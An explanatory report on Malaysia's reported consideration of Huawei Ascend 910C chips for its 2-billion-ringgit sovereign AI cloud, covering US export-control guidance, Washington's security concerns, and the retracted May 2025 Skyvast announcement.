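# The US warning to Malaysia over using Huawei AI chips

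## What are the chips, the Malaysian project and the US rules involved?

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning towards using chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). US officials had warned in 2025 that anyone who used those chips, anywhere in the world, might be breaking US export law. Malaysia had signed nothing when the story appeared. In November 2026 the US government offered money and help from American companies for the project.

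The September news reports count as one piece of evidence because they all stem from a single Bloomberg story. Its reporters, Faris Mokhtar, Mackenzie Hawkins and Niki Koswanage, relied on unnamed people who were not authorized to speak publicly. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* is a reprint of that story. Other outlets followed it, and The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* says that the outlet had not verified the report.

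### The Ascend 910C and its rivals

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. Large models need hundreds or thousands of accelerators, linked by fast connections so that they work as one machine. Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) are the two top American makers. Huawei sells its own accelerators under the name Ascend.

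The chip under evaluation in Malaysia is the Ascend 910C, Huawei's flagship, which combines two processor dies in one package. Huawei's accelerators still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, according to Bloomberg. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap lists the 910C at about 800 trillion calculations per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. Nvidia lists its B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, at about 2,250 trillion in the same format, nearly three times as much. Both figures are peak rates, and real workloads run below them. Nvidia scheduled a faster generation, Rubin, for 2026.

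A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a cluster that works as a single computer, holds up to 384 910C chips (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Based on Huawei's peak figure for the chip, the cluster would perform about 307 quadrillion calculations per second, which on paper equals about 137 Nvidia B200s. This approach requires more electricity, floor space and networking, and engineers have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software. These drawbacks may well be acceptable to a government that wants a secure national system and isn't trying to train the world's largest model.

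Huawei also has a newer line, the Ascend 950, but Bloomberg's sources said that Malaysia was looking at the 910C and that the 950 remained in limited production. Huawei's roadmap lists the first 950 at about 1,000 trillion calculations per second in an 8-bit format, which trades some precision for speed. Nvidia's B200 reaches roughly 4,500 trillion. If Malaysia had waited for the 950, it would have got a more modern chip, probably in small quantities, and most of the gap with Nvidia would have remained.

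Huawei lacks a government customer abroad for its AI chips. Demand at home is growing, and The Next Web reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is planning a large order for a new data centre. Outside China, Huawei has courted buyers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and it is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, which led US officials to prepare a counterbid. A Malaysian purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. The Next Web judges that this precedent would be worth more to Huawei than the 2 billion ringgit. That opinion is reasonable, since nobody has said how many chips Malaysia would buy and much of the budget could go on buildings, power and software.

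### The sovereign AI project

Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage in somebody else's data centre. In a "sovereign" cloud, a state keeps the machines and data on its own territory and under its own law. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim spoke of such a plan after a meeting of Malaysia's digital economy council in early October 2025, according to *Anwar: Malaysia To Establish Sovereign AI Cloud* (Chee, 2025). About a week later Anwar, who is also finance minister, included it in the 2026 national budget. He assigned the project to the communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), with an investment of 2 billion ringgit, according to Sinar Daily's *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'*. The dollar value varies with the exchange rate, and the press put it at $494 million in September 2026 and $486 million in November.

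Official descriptions of the project's purpose are broad. In his budget speech, Anwar named data sovereignty and better national AI capabilities. MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2026*, a statement from the state body that coordinates digital policy, lists the cloud and a submarine cable scheme under digital infrastructure, and credits the two with strengthening data sovereignty, resilience and connectivity. Bloomberg reported that the data the system would keep inside Malaysia includes highly sensitive government information, as well as military and intelligence files. Some of Malaysia's intelligence comes from other governments, so the choice of supplier matters to them too.

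Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecommunications company, publicly welcomed the project the day after the budget, according to The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt's commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025). Bloomberg's sources later said the government had chosen it as the key operator after a public tender. The company did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, so the evidence for its appointment, unlike that for the budget, comes from unnamed sources.

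Telekom Malaysia has a partnership with Huawei and uses Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure, but its existing AI computing service runs on Nvidia chips. Its selection therefore made Huawei a convenient supplier but did not settle which AI chips the project would use. According to the same sources, some members of the Trump administration complained that American companies had not had enough opportunity to compete. In September the Malaysian government was discussing another tender in which Nvidia and others could bid more directly.

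On 18 November the White House announced, in a fact sheet on President Trump's trip to Asia, that a US consortium will build a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government. Stan (2026), in *'Whoever wins SI wins'*, pointed out that the White House did not name the consortium and that several technology items in the fact sheet were intentions, negotiations or offers. MCMC described the arrangement more cautiously, saying that the Malaysian government leads the project, US firms may take part, and Malaysia decides on design, procurement and operation (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*, 2026). The Thai business news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that under MCMC's conditions US companies would have to satisfy Malaysian law, procurement procedures and technical and security requirements, and the parties would first have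 to reach the relevant agreements.

The US offer is $50 million, about a tenth of Malaysia's budget for the project. *Trump unveils $22b of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne, describes the sum only as an offer of support. *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026), a Dow Jones story carried by Morningstar, reports that the United States indicated that it intends to provide the money as financing, along with technical assistance and training. Neither story mentions a choice of AI chip. An American role in the project makes a Huawei system less likely, but MCMC's wording leaves Malaysia free to buy what it wants.

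### Why Malaysia wants domestic control, and why Huawei

The Malaysian government says it wants to protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws. Anwar has in mind the US Cloud Act of 2018, which Trump signed during his first term. It allows US courts to compel American technology companies to hand over electronic data they control, even if the data is stored abroad. A US court could therefore order an American cloud company to hand over files that a Malaysian ministry stores with it in Johor.

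Anwar has criticised the Act at least twice. In April 2026 he told university students that he did not consider it reasonable, and asked "how does one argue with President Trump?" In July, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026), he told a conference in Kuala Lumpur that the Act gave companies established in the United States "the right to penetrate and get all the data" from the countries where they invest. This overstates the law, which requires companies to obey valid legal demands but gives them no right to their customers' data. In the same answer, Anwar said the law was America's own decision and "nothing can be done" about it. He presented a sovereign cloud for critical security and personal data as Malaysia's way of protecting itself, but conceded that such protection has limits in a globalised world.

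The Cloud Act explains the choice of operator much better than the choice of Huawei chips, although The Next Web says of the latter that "the reason is data, not price". A court order under the Act goes to a company that has possession, custody or control of the data, and Nvidia does not gain control of a ministry's files by selling Telekom Malaysia the processors that work on them. A Malaysian company could run a sovereign cloud on Nvidia chips, as Telekom Malaysia already does with its AI service, and largely avoid the problem that Anwar describes. MCMC's November statement supports this reading. In it, MCMC promises that infrastructure and data will stay in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control", which is nearly the wording of the Act's test, and invites American firms to take part.

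Price and supply offer a more direct reason to buy from Huawei. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) stresses Huawei's steep discounts during a global memory chip shortage that could last through 2030. Accelerators need large amounts of fast memory, so a shortage raises their price and lengthens the wait for them. One person familiar with the discussions in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regards the decision as purely commercial, which fits this explanation. But the price Huawei offered Malaysia is not public, and a government that wanted to keep a purchase out of the rivalry between the United States and China would also call it "purely commercial".

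Malaysia's existing ties with Huawei probably matter too. In July 2026 Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Cyber Security Agency, with Anwar present. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026), it covers joint research, training, intelligence sharing and work on cryptographic tools. A government that already works with Huawei on cybersecurity is unlikely to see the company as US officials do. Anwar has also said that Malaysia does not want to be a mere consumer of foreign technology, and his administration has encouraged local telecoms companies to propose AI systems with foreign partners. This supports a Malaysian role in the project, whichever country the chips come from.

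### The US agency and its rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It issues licences, keeps lists of restricted buyers and investigates violations. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

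BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. The first test is whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Goods of US origin are subject to it anywhere in the world. Some foreign-made goods are too, for example if they contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, or if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. The second case falls under the foreign direct product rule, which can extend US law to a chip that a Chinese company designed and sold to a Malaysian one.

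The BIS Entity List names organisations to which nobody may supply specified items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS adds an organisation when it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. It added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States in May 2019, citing, among other grounds, a US indictment that accused Huawei of obstructing justice and of conspiring to obtain financial services from the United States for business in Iran, in breach of sanctions. Huawei pleaded not guilty. The listing restricts what others may supply to Huawei but does not in itself forbid anyone to buy from it, so Telekom Malaysia could build a cloud with Huawei technology. BIS based its warning about the 910C on another part of the EAR, General Prohibition 10, which concerns dealing in an item while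 knowing of an export violation connected with it.

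## What did Washington tell Malaysia about Huawei chips?

US officials gave Malaysia two reasons to avoid Huawei's AI chips. The first was export law, the subject of their public, worldwide warning in 2025. They also told Malaysian officials privately that they were worried about Huawei equipment handling intelligence material, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

Bloomberg's story of 7 September 2026, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted, covers four separate communications:

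| Message | Speaker | Audience | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the Ascend 910C could violate US export rules | BIS | Everyone, worldwide | 13 May 2025 | Published guidance |
| A rebuke over "a similar issue" | "The US", with no office or person named | Malaysia | 2025, exact date unknown | Bloomberg's own statement, with no source given |
| Worry about Huawei hardware handling intelligence material | "Officials in Washington" | Their Malaysian counterparts | Before 7 September 2026, exact date unknown | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
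| "Untrusted suppliers" threaten national security | A State Department spokesperson | Bloomberg and its readers | Published 7 September 2026 | On-record statement |

### The guidance and the private rebuke of 2025

BIS guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and addressed all users, so Malaysia received the same warning as everyone else. The Commerce Department first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. It later reworded this as an alert to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, according to the trade news site Developing Telecoms. Under the original wording, every user would be breaking the law, while the revised wording leaves open whether a particular user has done so. Bloomberg kept to the milder version, writing that use of the 910C "could violate" US regulations.

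Elsewhere in the story, Bloomberg described the 2025 warnings as warnings "not to buy" this hardware. It is unclear whether that loosely describes the guidance or refers to something officials told Malaysia directly. A government told that a purchase may be illegal can take legal advice and perhaps conclude that the risk is small, but a good legal opinion won't help much if the US has made a political demand not to buy. The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that no government had yet tested the US position by publicly refusing to follow it.

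Bloomberg wrote that the United States "privately lambasted" Malaysia in 2025, but did not identify who delivered the rebuke or who received it, and did not quote it. The rebuke almost certainly concerned a plan for a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, because the story's next paragraph recalls that a Malaysian deputy minister announced the system in May 2025 and her office quickly retracted the announcement.

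It is uncertain whether the rebuke came before or after the retraction. Kannan (2026), in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, wrote that the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks "following US pushback". Bloomberg instead reported that the office retracted them when Bloomberg contacted it, and gave no explanation. Kannan offers no further evidence that the rebuke came first, so it can't safely be treated as the cause of the retraction.

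David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reacted publicly that week, writing on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", according to the Taipei Times (2025). He was defending the administration's decision to scrap Biden-era limits on chip sales, not asking Malaysia to do anything. Huawei said at the time that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. If that is right, the private rebuke was about a plan to buy chips rather than a completed purchase.

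### The security concerns about the national project

Officials in Washington told their Malaysian counterparts that they were worried about Huawei hardware handling intelligence material, including sensitive information from foreign governments, according to Bloomberg's sources. This is the only part of the warning that Bloomberg tied to private talks about the current project. Bloomberg didn't date the talks, but they presumably took place between October 2025, when Anwar first presented the project, and early September 2026.

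Bloomberg did not name the foreign governments either. Malaysia has had defence ties with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore under the Five Power Defence Arrangements since 1971, and it works with the United States on counterterrorism. Intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. A partner that distrusts the computers Malaysia uses to store and analyse shared files therefore has reason to care who supplies them, even though the project is Malaysia's.

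Anyone who controls an AI chip's software and maintenance could in principle copy the customer's data or shut the system down. The chip needs firmware (the basic software built into the device), drivers and programming libraries, and most of these come from its maker, as do later updates. The maker may also send engineers to install and repair the machines. American critics of Huawei usually add that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that it would spy on its customers for the Chinese government.

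As with Nvidia, selling the chips would not by itself give Huawei custody of the files. The risk grows with how much access Huawei keeps after the sale. Telekom Malaysia could reduce the risk by disconnecting the system from the internet, testing updates before installing them and using its own engineers, but it would still depend on Huawei to fix faulty software. Bloomberg reported no evidence of a backdoor in Ascend chips, and the State Department offered none in the remarks that Bloomberg printed. The reported US concern is about what Huawei could do, or what the Chinese government could make it do.

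A State Department spokesperson made a broader version of this argument on the record, telling Bloomberg that authoritarian regimes can manipulate, disrupt or control "untrusted suppliers". The spokesperson said that such regimes care too little about privacy and human rights and readily use economic coercion and force, and that these suppliers "pose a potent threat" to critical infrastructure, personal privacy, intellectual property and national security.

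The spokesperson named neither China nor Huawei, but the context leaves little doubt that the warning was about Huawei. Bloomberg was reporting on a possible Huawei purchase, and American diplomats called Huawei "untrusted" in 2020 while trying to keep its equipment out of other countries' 5G networks. Still, a general statement about suppliers commits the US government to less than an accusation against one company would. The spokesperson also did not demand that Malaysia reject a particular bid.

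The rest of the statement was friendly. The spokesperson called Malaysia an important partner and a growing market and manufacturing hub for technology products, and mentioned the trade agreement the two countries reached in 2025. The US government has a commercial reason to be polite, because a public threat could unsettle American investments in Malaysia. The country has one of the world's fastest-growing AI data centre industries, largely because American firms have built there, and Deccan Chronicle describes it as an important market for Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

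The US government's only on-the-record statement for Bloomberg's story was about trust in suppliers. The printed remarks do not mention export law, the 910C or the 2025 guidance. Bloomberg may have left out part of the answer, and the government did not withdraw its legal position by leaving it out of a press statement.

The United States also wants to sell its own AI technology. Asked about the discussions with Malaysia, another US official, whom Bloomberg did not name, said that American technology was unmatched and that promoting AI exports was a top priority. The administration was preparing packages of AI hardware, software and applications for the Global South, possibly with government financing, because it did not want China to dominate AI data centres as it had come to dominate telecommunications. Malaysian officials therefore have some reason to discount its security advice. The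 point about shared intelligence is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the United States would want to protect the secrets it shares even if it had no chips to sell.

### Export law and security are separate objections

The export-law argument depends on how the chip was made and what the buyer knows about it, while the security argument depends on who supplies and maintains the chip and what data it processes. The export-law argument would fully apply to a Malaysian university that used 910C chips to forecast floods, but US intelligence officials would have little to worry about. If Huawei could make an accelerator without any American technology, the legal objection might disappear, but US officials would presumably still object to using it to process military files.

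The security and legal problems also have different remedies. Malaysia could keep its intelligence and military files on separate machines from another supplier and use Huawei chips for ordinary government work. That would address much of the security concern that Bloomberg's sources described, though perhaps not the State Department's wider concern about critical infrastructure. It would not change the legal status of the 910C. BIS could settle the legal question by giving permission or withdrawing its guidance, but that would not address officials' worries about intelligence.

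To punish a buyer for an export violation, BIS would have to show that the buyer broke its rules, and the buyer could dispute both the facts and the law. A government that no longer trusts Malaysia's computers can share less intelligence without going through any such process. Bloomberg did not report that any government had threatened this. It is an inference from how intelligence partnerships work, but it may well be a more practical worry for Malaysia's security officials than a legal case in the United States.

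The headline "despite US warning" reads differently when the US objections are considered separately. The explicit warning about export law dates from 2025 and was addressed to the world. The private concerns that Bloomberg linked to the national project were about intelligence material. Nothing in the story shows that US officials repeated the legal warning to Malaysia in connection with this project. They may have done so, and Malaysian officials almost certainly knew about the guidance, which had embarrassed their government in 2025. But the evidence doesn't establish that the United States told Malaysia in 2026 that this purchase would be illegal.

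There is no published letter from the US government to Malaysia about the project, and no official, named or unnamed, specified a penalty for Malaysia or Telekom Malaysia. There was also no signed contract, and Wang noted a day after the story that Malaysia had not announced a decision on a supplier.

The number of chips is also unknown. The figure of 3,000 comes from the May 2025 plan, which the Malaysian investment ministry called a private project, and there is no basis for applying it to the 2 billion ringgit plan. Without a number, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Huawei would supply the whole system or a small part of it. This matters to the security argument because a small, separate cluster would be easier to keep away from sensitive files.

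### Malaysia's response

Bloomberg's story included no public answer from the Malaysian government to either objection, only the anonymous remark that the government regarded its decision as purely commercial. The Prime Minister's Office, which also heads the national security council, and the Ministry of Digital did not respond to requests for comment. Huawei, Nvidia and AMD did not comment either.

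That position does not answer the American arguments. Export controls apply to commercial purchases, so a buyer's business motive is no defence. A good price also doesn't assure a foreign government that its information will be safe. The investment ministry did address the legal point in 2025, when it promised "full compliance with all applicable export control laws". The word "applicable" left Malaysia room to argue that a US rule does not govern a sale between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one.

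The government's reported plans also suggest that it didn't see the choice as purely commercial. Sources in Deccan Chronicle's text said that officials from the national security council were due to travel to Washington later in September to discuss the issue. Bloomberg placed this immediately after the State Department's remarks on untrusted suppliers, so "the issue" probably means data security.

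The other sign of flexibility was talk of a second tender, which Anwar's government had not announced. Bloomberg wrote that "the likes of Nvidia" could compete in it, and mentioned AMD only as a company that had not commented. Kannan named AMD as a possible competitor too, which is a natural reading, since AMD is the other main American maker of AI chips.

It is unclear what the new tender would have covered, since the project already had an operator, Telekom Malaysia. Chip makers usually sell to an operator or join a consortium, and seldom run a government cloud themselves, so the government may have planned to seek bids only for the hardware and keep Telekom Malaysia in its role. It could also have meant to reopen the whole contract, in which case Telekom Malaysia would have lost the position it had won.

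A second tender would address the American complaint about the first. It might not exclude Huawei, since Bloomberg reported no plan to do so. Huawei's chances would depend largely on the tender's conditions. If price weighed most, the steep discounts Semafor mentioned would help Huawei. A requirement that the new system run the same software as Telekom Malaysia's existing AI service would help Nvidia. Malaysia could also ask bidders to show that their chips comply with export rules, which Huawei would find difficult while the BIS guidance stands.

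### The Washington talks and the position in December 2026

No public report of the national security council's visit had appeared by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the officials travelled in September, whom they met, or whether the two sides agreed on anything. The visit may still have taken place, since security officials often meet without announcing it and would have an obvious reason to keep a discussion of intelligence sharing private.

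There were no public reports that Malaysia had opened the second tender, chosen a supplier of AI chips or signed a contract for them. The main public development was the White House's November announcement of an American consortium for the project, after which neither government publicly ruled Huawei in or out. No published account connects the announcement to the September talks, though it may have resulted from them.

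An American bid also has a complication, because suppliers have needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia since 19 November 2026. US officials would have little reason to refuse a licence for a project they have offered to help finance, but the requirement gives them a say over the equipment that they did not have in September.

In December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Johari said that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of these customers and needed the names to stop unauthorized re-exports. The request concerns American chips leaving Malaysia for China and does not show whether the Malaysian government will buy Chinese chips.

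In a South China Morning Post interview published on 24 November, Anwar said that US curbs on advanced chips would not deter Malaysia from working with China and Chinese firms, according to AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026). He denied leaning towards either power but said he generally found Beijing easier to deal with because of cultural and regional ties. He also said that China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with the United States. He did not mention Huawei or the sovereign AI project in the remarks AsiaOne carried. The interview took place before Anwar met President Xi Jinping at that month's APEC summit in Shenzhen, so he may have spoken before the White House announcement.

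Anwar accepted that the United States could forbid an American company to export to China, and promised that Malaysia would observe such a condition "because that is the agreement you have with your company". He added that this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese companies that make their own decisions. On that view, American rules bind American companies and the goods they sell. The BIS guidance goes much further and covers a Malaysian operator that buys a Chinese chip from a Chinese company. Anwar's view seems incompatible with such a rule, but he did not say so, or say what Malaysia would do if the United States tried to enforce it.

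## Why did Malaysia withdraw a Huawei chip announcement in May 2025?

The Malaysian government has not publicly explained the withdrawal. It probably wanted to avoid a clash with the United States, which had published its warning about Ascend chips six days before the announcement. There is no proof that a US official asked Malaysia to withdraw the announcement. The government also had a domestic reason for the withdrawal, because a deputy minister had presented a private company's plan as a national one.

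### The Skyvast agreement and the speech of 19 May

The plan grew out of a memorandum of understanding that Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary exchanged on 10 April 2025 with Skyvast, a private Malaysian company that runs data centres and rents out AI computing power. Such a memorandum normally states intentions and is not an order for goods. The companies planned a "sovereign AI cloud" using Huawei's Ascend chips, and Skyvast would find customers for it in Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo attended the exchange, and his ministry named the Ascend chips in a press release, *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies* (2025). TechNode Global described the project as the first Ascend deployment outside the Chinese market.

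On Monday 19 May, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching launched the project as Malaysia's "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". She called it "a national declaration" and a "strategic national asset", according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025). In prepared remarks that Bloomberg reviewed, she said Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. She did not name the Ascend model.

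The system launched that day was only one server with eight Ascend chips, according to the communications ministry, as reported in Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*. Even if these were 910Cs, their combined peak speed would be less than that of three Nvidia B200s. The 3,000 chips were part of a plan that Skyvast announced with Leadyo, a Chinese technology company. The state news agency Bernama described them only as "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI accelerator) and did not name a maker. The claim that all 3,000 would come from Huawei therefore rests mainly on Teo's speech.

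The server hosted one of DeepSeek's large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. DeepSeek publishes models for anyone to download, so Skyvast could have installed one without a contract with the company.

Skyvast was private but had government customers, and Bernama listed the Prime Minister's Office and Teo's ministry among the early users. Teo promised that Malaysians would manage the data on servers in Malaysia, according to w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (2025). But at the same event, she witnessed the launch of a data zone linking Cyberjaya, a Malaysian technology hub, with a free trade zone in Shanghai. That could have given US officials another reason to object, though Sacks did not mention it in his quoted remarks.

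### Sacks's post and the retraction

Sacks presumably used "the full Chinese stack" to mean Huawei chips running a DeepSeek model. The Taipei Times reported that he wrote that the Trump administration was scrapping the Biden-era limits "just in time". He argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei, and he could cite Teo's speech as a timely example against American supporters of the old limits.

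On 20 May, Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei. The retraction came shortly after Sacks's post, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Other outlets relied on Bloomberg's report. Fortune asked Teo's office for comment but got no immediate reply (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*).

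A sentence about the chips also disappeared from a Malaysian news story. The copy that The Vibes supplied to the news aggregator Newswav includes the claim that 3,000 Ascend chips would form "the backbone of the country's AI grid". The version on The Vibes' own site is almost identical but lacks that sentence. It is unclear who removed it, when or why, so the removal is weak evidence of a wider effort to erase the claim.

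Huawei denied selling any Ascend chips in Malaysia and repeated that denial to Fortune. It also denied that the government had bought any. These denials conflict with the communications ministry's account of the launch only if Huawei sold the eight chips itself. Huawei could have lent them for a demonstration, or another company could have supplied the server. The ministry may also have misidentified the chips. No published account resolves the discrepancy.

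### The trade ministry's statement of 21 May

The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) went further on Wednesday, saying in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) that the government had not "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" the Skyvast project. The project was also not part of any agreement between governments or any national technology programme. MITI said a government AI system would first have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks.

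The government may well have had no part in developing or coordinating the project, since Skyvast had no government ownership. The claim that it had not endorsed the project is much harder to accept, because a minister had attended the signing in April and a deputy minister had praised the project at its launch as a national asset. MITI could fairly have made the narrower claim that the cabinet had never approved the project.

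MITI reassured the US government without naming the United States or accepting that the BIS guidance bound Malaysia. Besides its promise on export control laws, it committed Malaysia to comply with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". That looks like a reference to the week-old BIS document, although BIS is an American agency. MITI tied these commitments to a multilateral system centred on the World Trade Organization and reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests".

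Malaysia also had reason to avoid naming the guidance. China had publicly objected to it that Monday. On the day of MITI's statement, China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or individual that helped carry out the US measures, according to Lim. If Malaysia had said it was dropping Huawei chips because of the guidance, it might have entered a dispute with China.

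### Did US pressure cause the retreat?

US officials had enough time to intervene. The Vibes had reported the launch by 12:39 p.m. on Monday in Malaysia (12:39 a.m. in Washington), and w.media had reported the retraction by 9:04 p.m. on Tuesday (9:04 a.m. in Washington). Officials in Washington had a full working day between the two reports, and the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur could have acted sooner. US officials had already been pressing Malaysia that year to stop chips from being smuggled to China, so they knew which officials to contact.

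The wording of the retraction also suggests that the US position mattered. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei, whose involvement conflicted with the new guidance, but as far as Bloomberg reported, it did not withdraw her claims about a national AI system. Withdrawing those claims would have made more sense if the office had only wanted to correct the impression that a private project was a state one.

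The exact date of the private US rebuke in 2025 is unknown, which weakens it as evidence of why Malaysia withdrew the announcement. If US officials delivered it on 19 or 20 May, it could have caused the retraction. If they delivered it later on 20 May or early on 21 May, it could still have prompted MITI's statement, but a later rebuke could have caused neither. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* says that Malaysia distanced itself "once the White House raised concerns", but this could refer only to Sacks's public post.

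Some Trump officials saw the retreat as proof that the guidance was an effective deterrent, according to unnamed people in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Those officials had an interest in believing that their policy worked, but their view is plausible. Even without a private demand, Malaysia could have read the warning and dropped its plan for fear of the consequences.

In May 2025, Malaysia had more to lose than to gain from a quarrel with the United States over 3,000 Huawei chips. It was negotiating over a 24% US tariff, which the Trump administration had temporarily cut to 10%, and Trump was considering a separate tariff of at least 25% on imported chips. Malaysia exported $16.2 billion of chips to the United States in 2024, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*.

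The main rival explanation is that Teo overstepped. She was a deputy minister speaking at a company's launch, and she may have committed the government to a project that other ministries had not examined. MITI's emphasis on due diligence fits this account, but the account doesn't explain why the government acted within two days or why MITI brought up export controls. Most likely, Teo overstated the government's role, the American reaction made the mistake damaging, and her colleagues then corrected it.

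### What became of the Skyvast project?

CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* put the project's total at $160 million, including $60 million for GPUs. Skyvast planned to install 500 GPUs at first, then 2,000, and to reach 3,000 by the end of 2026. If the $60 million covered all 3,000, each would have cost about $20,000. Skyvast planned to split the computing power equally between the public and private sectors.

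The retraction did not cancel any of this. No one has reported that Skyvast needed government approval, and after MITI's statement CRN Asia wrote that the private project was going ahead. On the day of the launch, the listed Malaysian technology distributor VSTECS (2025) announced an agreement to market Skyvast's services to companies and public institutions. VSTECS did not mention Huawei or Ascend in its announcement, so Skyvast could have kept the agreement and used another company's chips.

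Public reporting on the project stops in mid-2025, so it is unclear whether Skyvast bought any of the 3,000 chips, switched to another supplier or gave up. Cancellation seems more likely than an unannounced success, since Skyvast and Huawei would both have wanted to advertise a working cluster of that size. But they might have kept a smaller one secret to avoid attention from the US government.

Malaysia also has no confirmed Ascend installation today. The most likely one is the eight-chip server from the launch, but nobody has publicly reported whether it is still running. In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 Huawei had offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs. Skyvast's 3,000 chips might therefore have been older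 910Bs, which the US guidance also named.

### How the 2025 and 2026 plans differ

| | 2025 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Project owner | Skyvast, a private company | The Malaysian government |
| Operator | Skyvast | Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, according to unnamed sources |
| Budget | $160 million | 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) |
| Huawei chips | Eight reported at launch, 3,000 planned | 910C under evaluation, number unknown |
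| Public commitment to Huawei | A deputy minister's speech, retracted the next day | None |

In 2025 the government could distance itself from the plan by calling it private. It could hardly do that in 2026, because the sovereign cloud was in the national budget. If Telekom Malaysia bought Huawei chips for the cloud, other governments would reasonably treat the purchase as Malaysia's decision.

The 2026 plan could also involve far more chips. At Skyvast's implied price of $20,000 each, a fifth of the new budget would buy nearly 5,000. This estimate is rough because Huawei's 2026 offer is secret and the earlier price may have covered more than the chips.

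The government was much more careful in 2026 about what it said in public. In 2025, Teo had announced Huawei's role before MITI's legal and reputational checks had taken place, according to the ministry. In 2026, the preference for Huawei became known only through unnamed sources, so the government could drop Huawei without retracting anything or continue negotiating with the company without publicly defying the United States.

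## Why does the United States treat Ascend chips as restricted everywhere?

BIS presumes that the design or manufacture of the Ascend 910C broke US export law. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) bars anyone who knows of such a breach from dealing in the goods involved, in any country. The restriction therefore still applies when a chip changes hands, whatever the buyer's nationality.

The argument comes from a three-page document of 13 May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). It has five steps:

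1. The chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, the US control category for advanced AI chips.
2. Its makers probably used American technology, software or equipment, which makes the chip subject to the EAR.
3. Designing or producing it therefore probably required a BIS licence.
4. If nobody obtained that licence, a violation of the EAR is tied to the chip.
5. Anyone who knows of the violation may not buy, use, finance or service the chip.

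BIS hedges its claims about how the chips were made with "likely" and "high probability", and it describes no particular factory or shipment.

### The performance threshold

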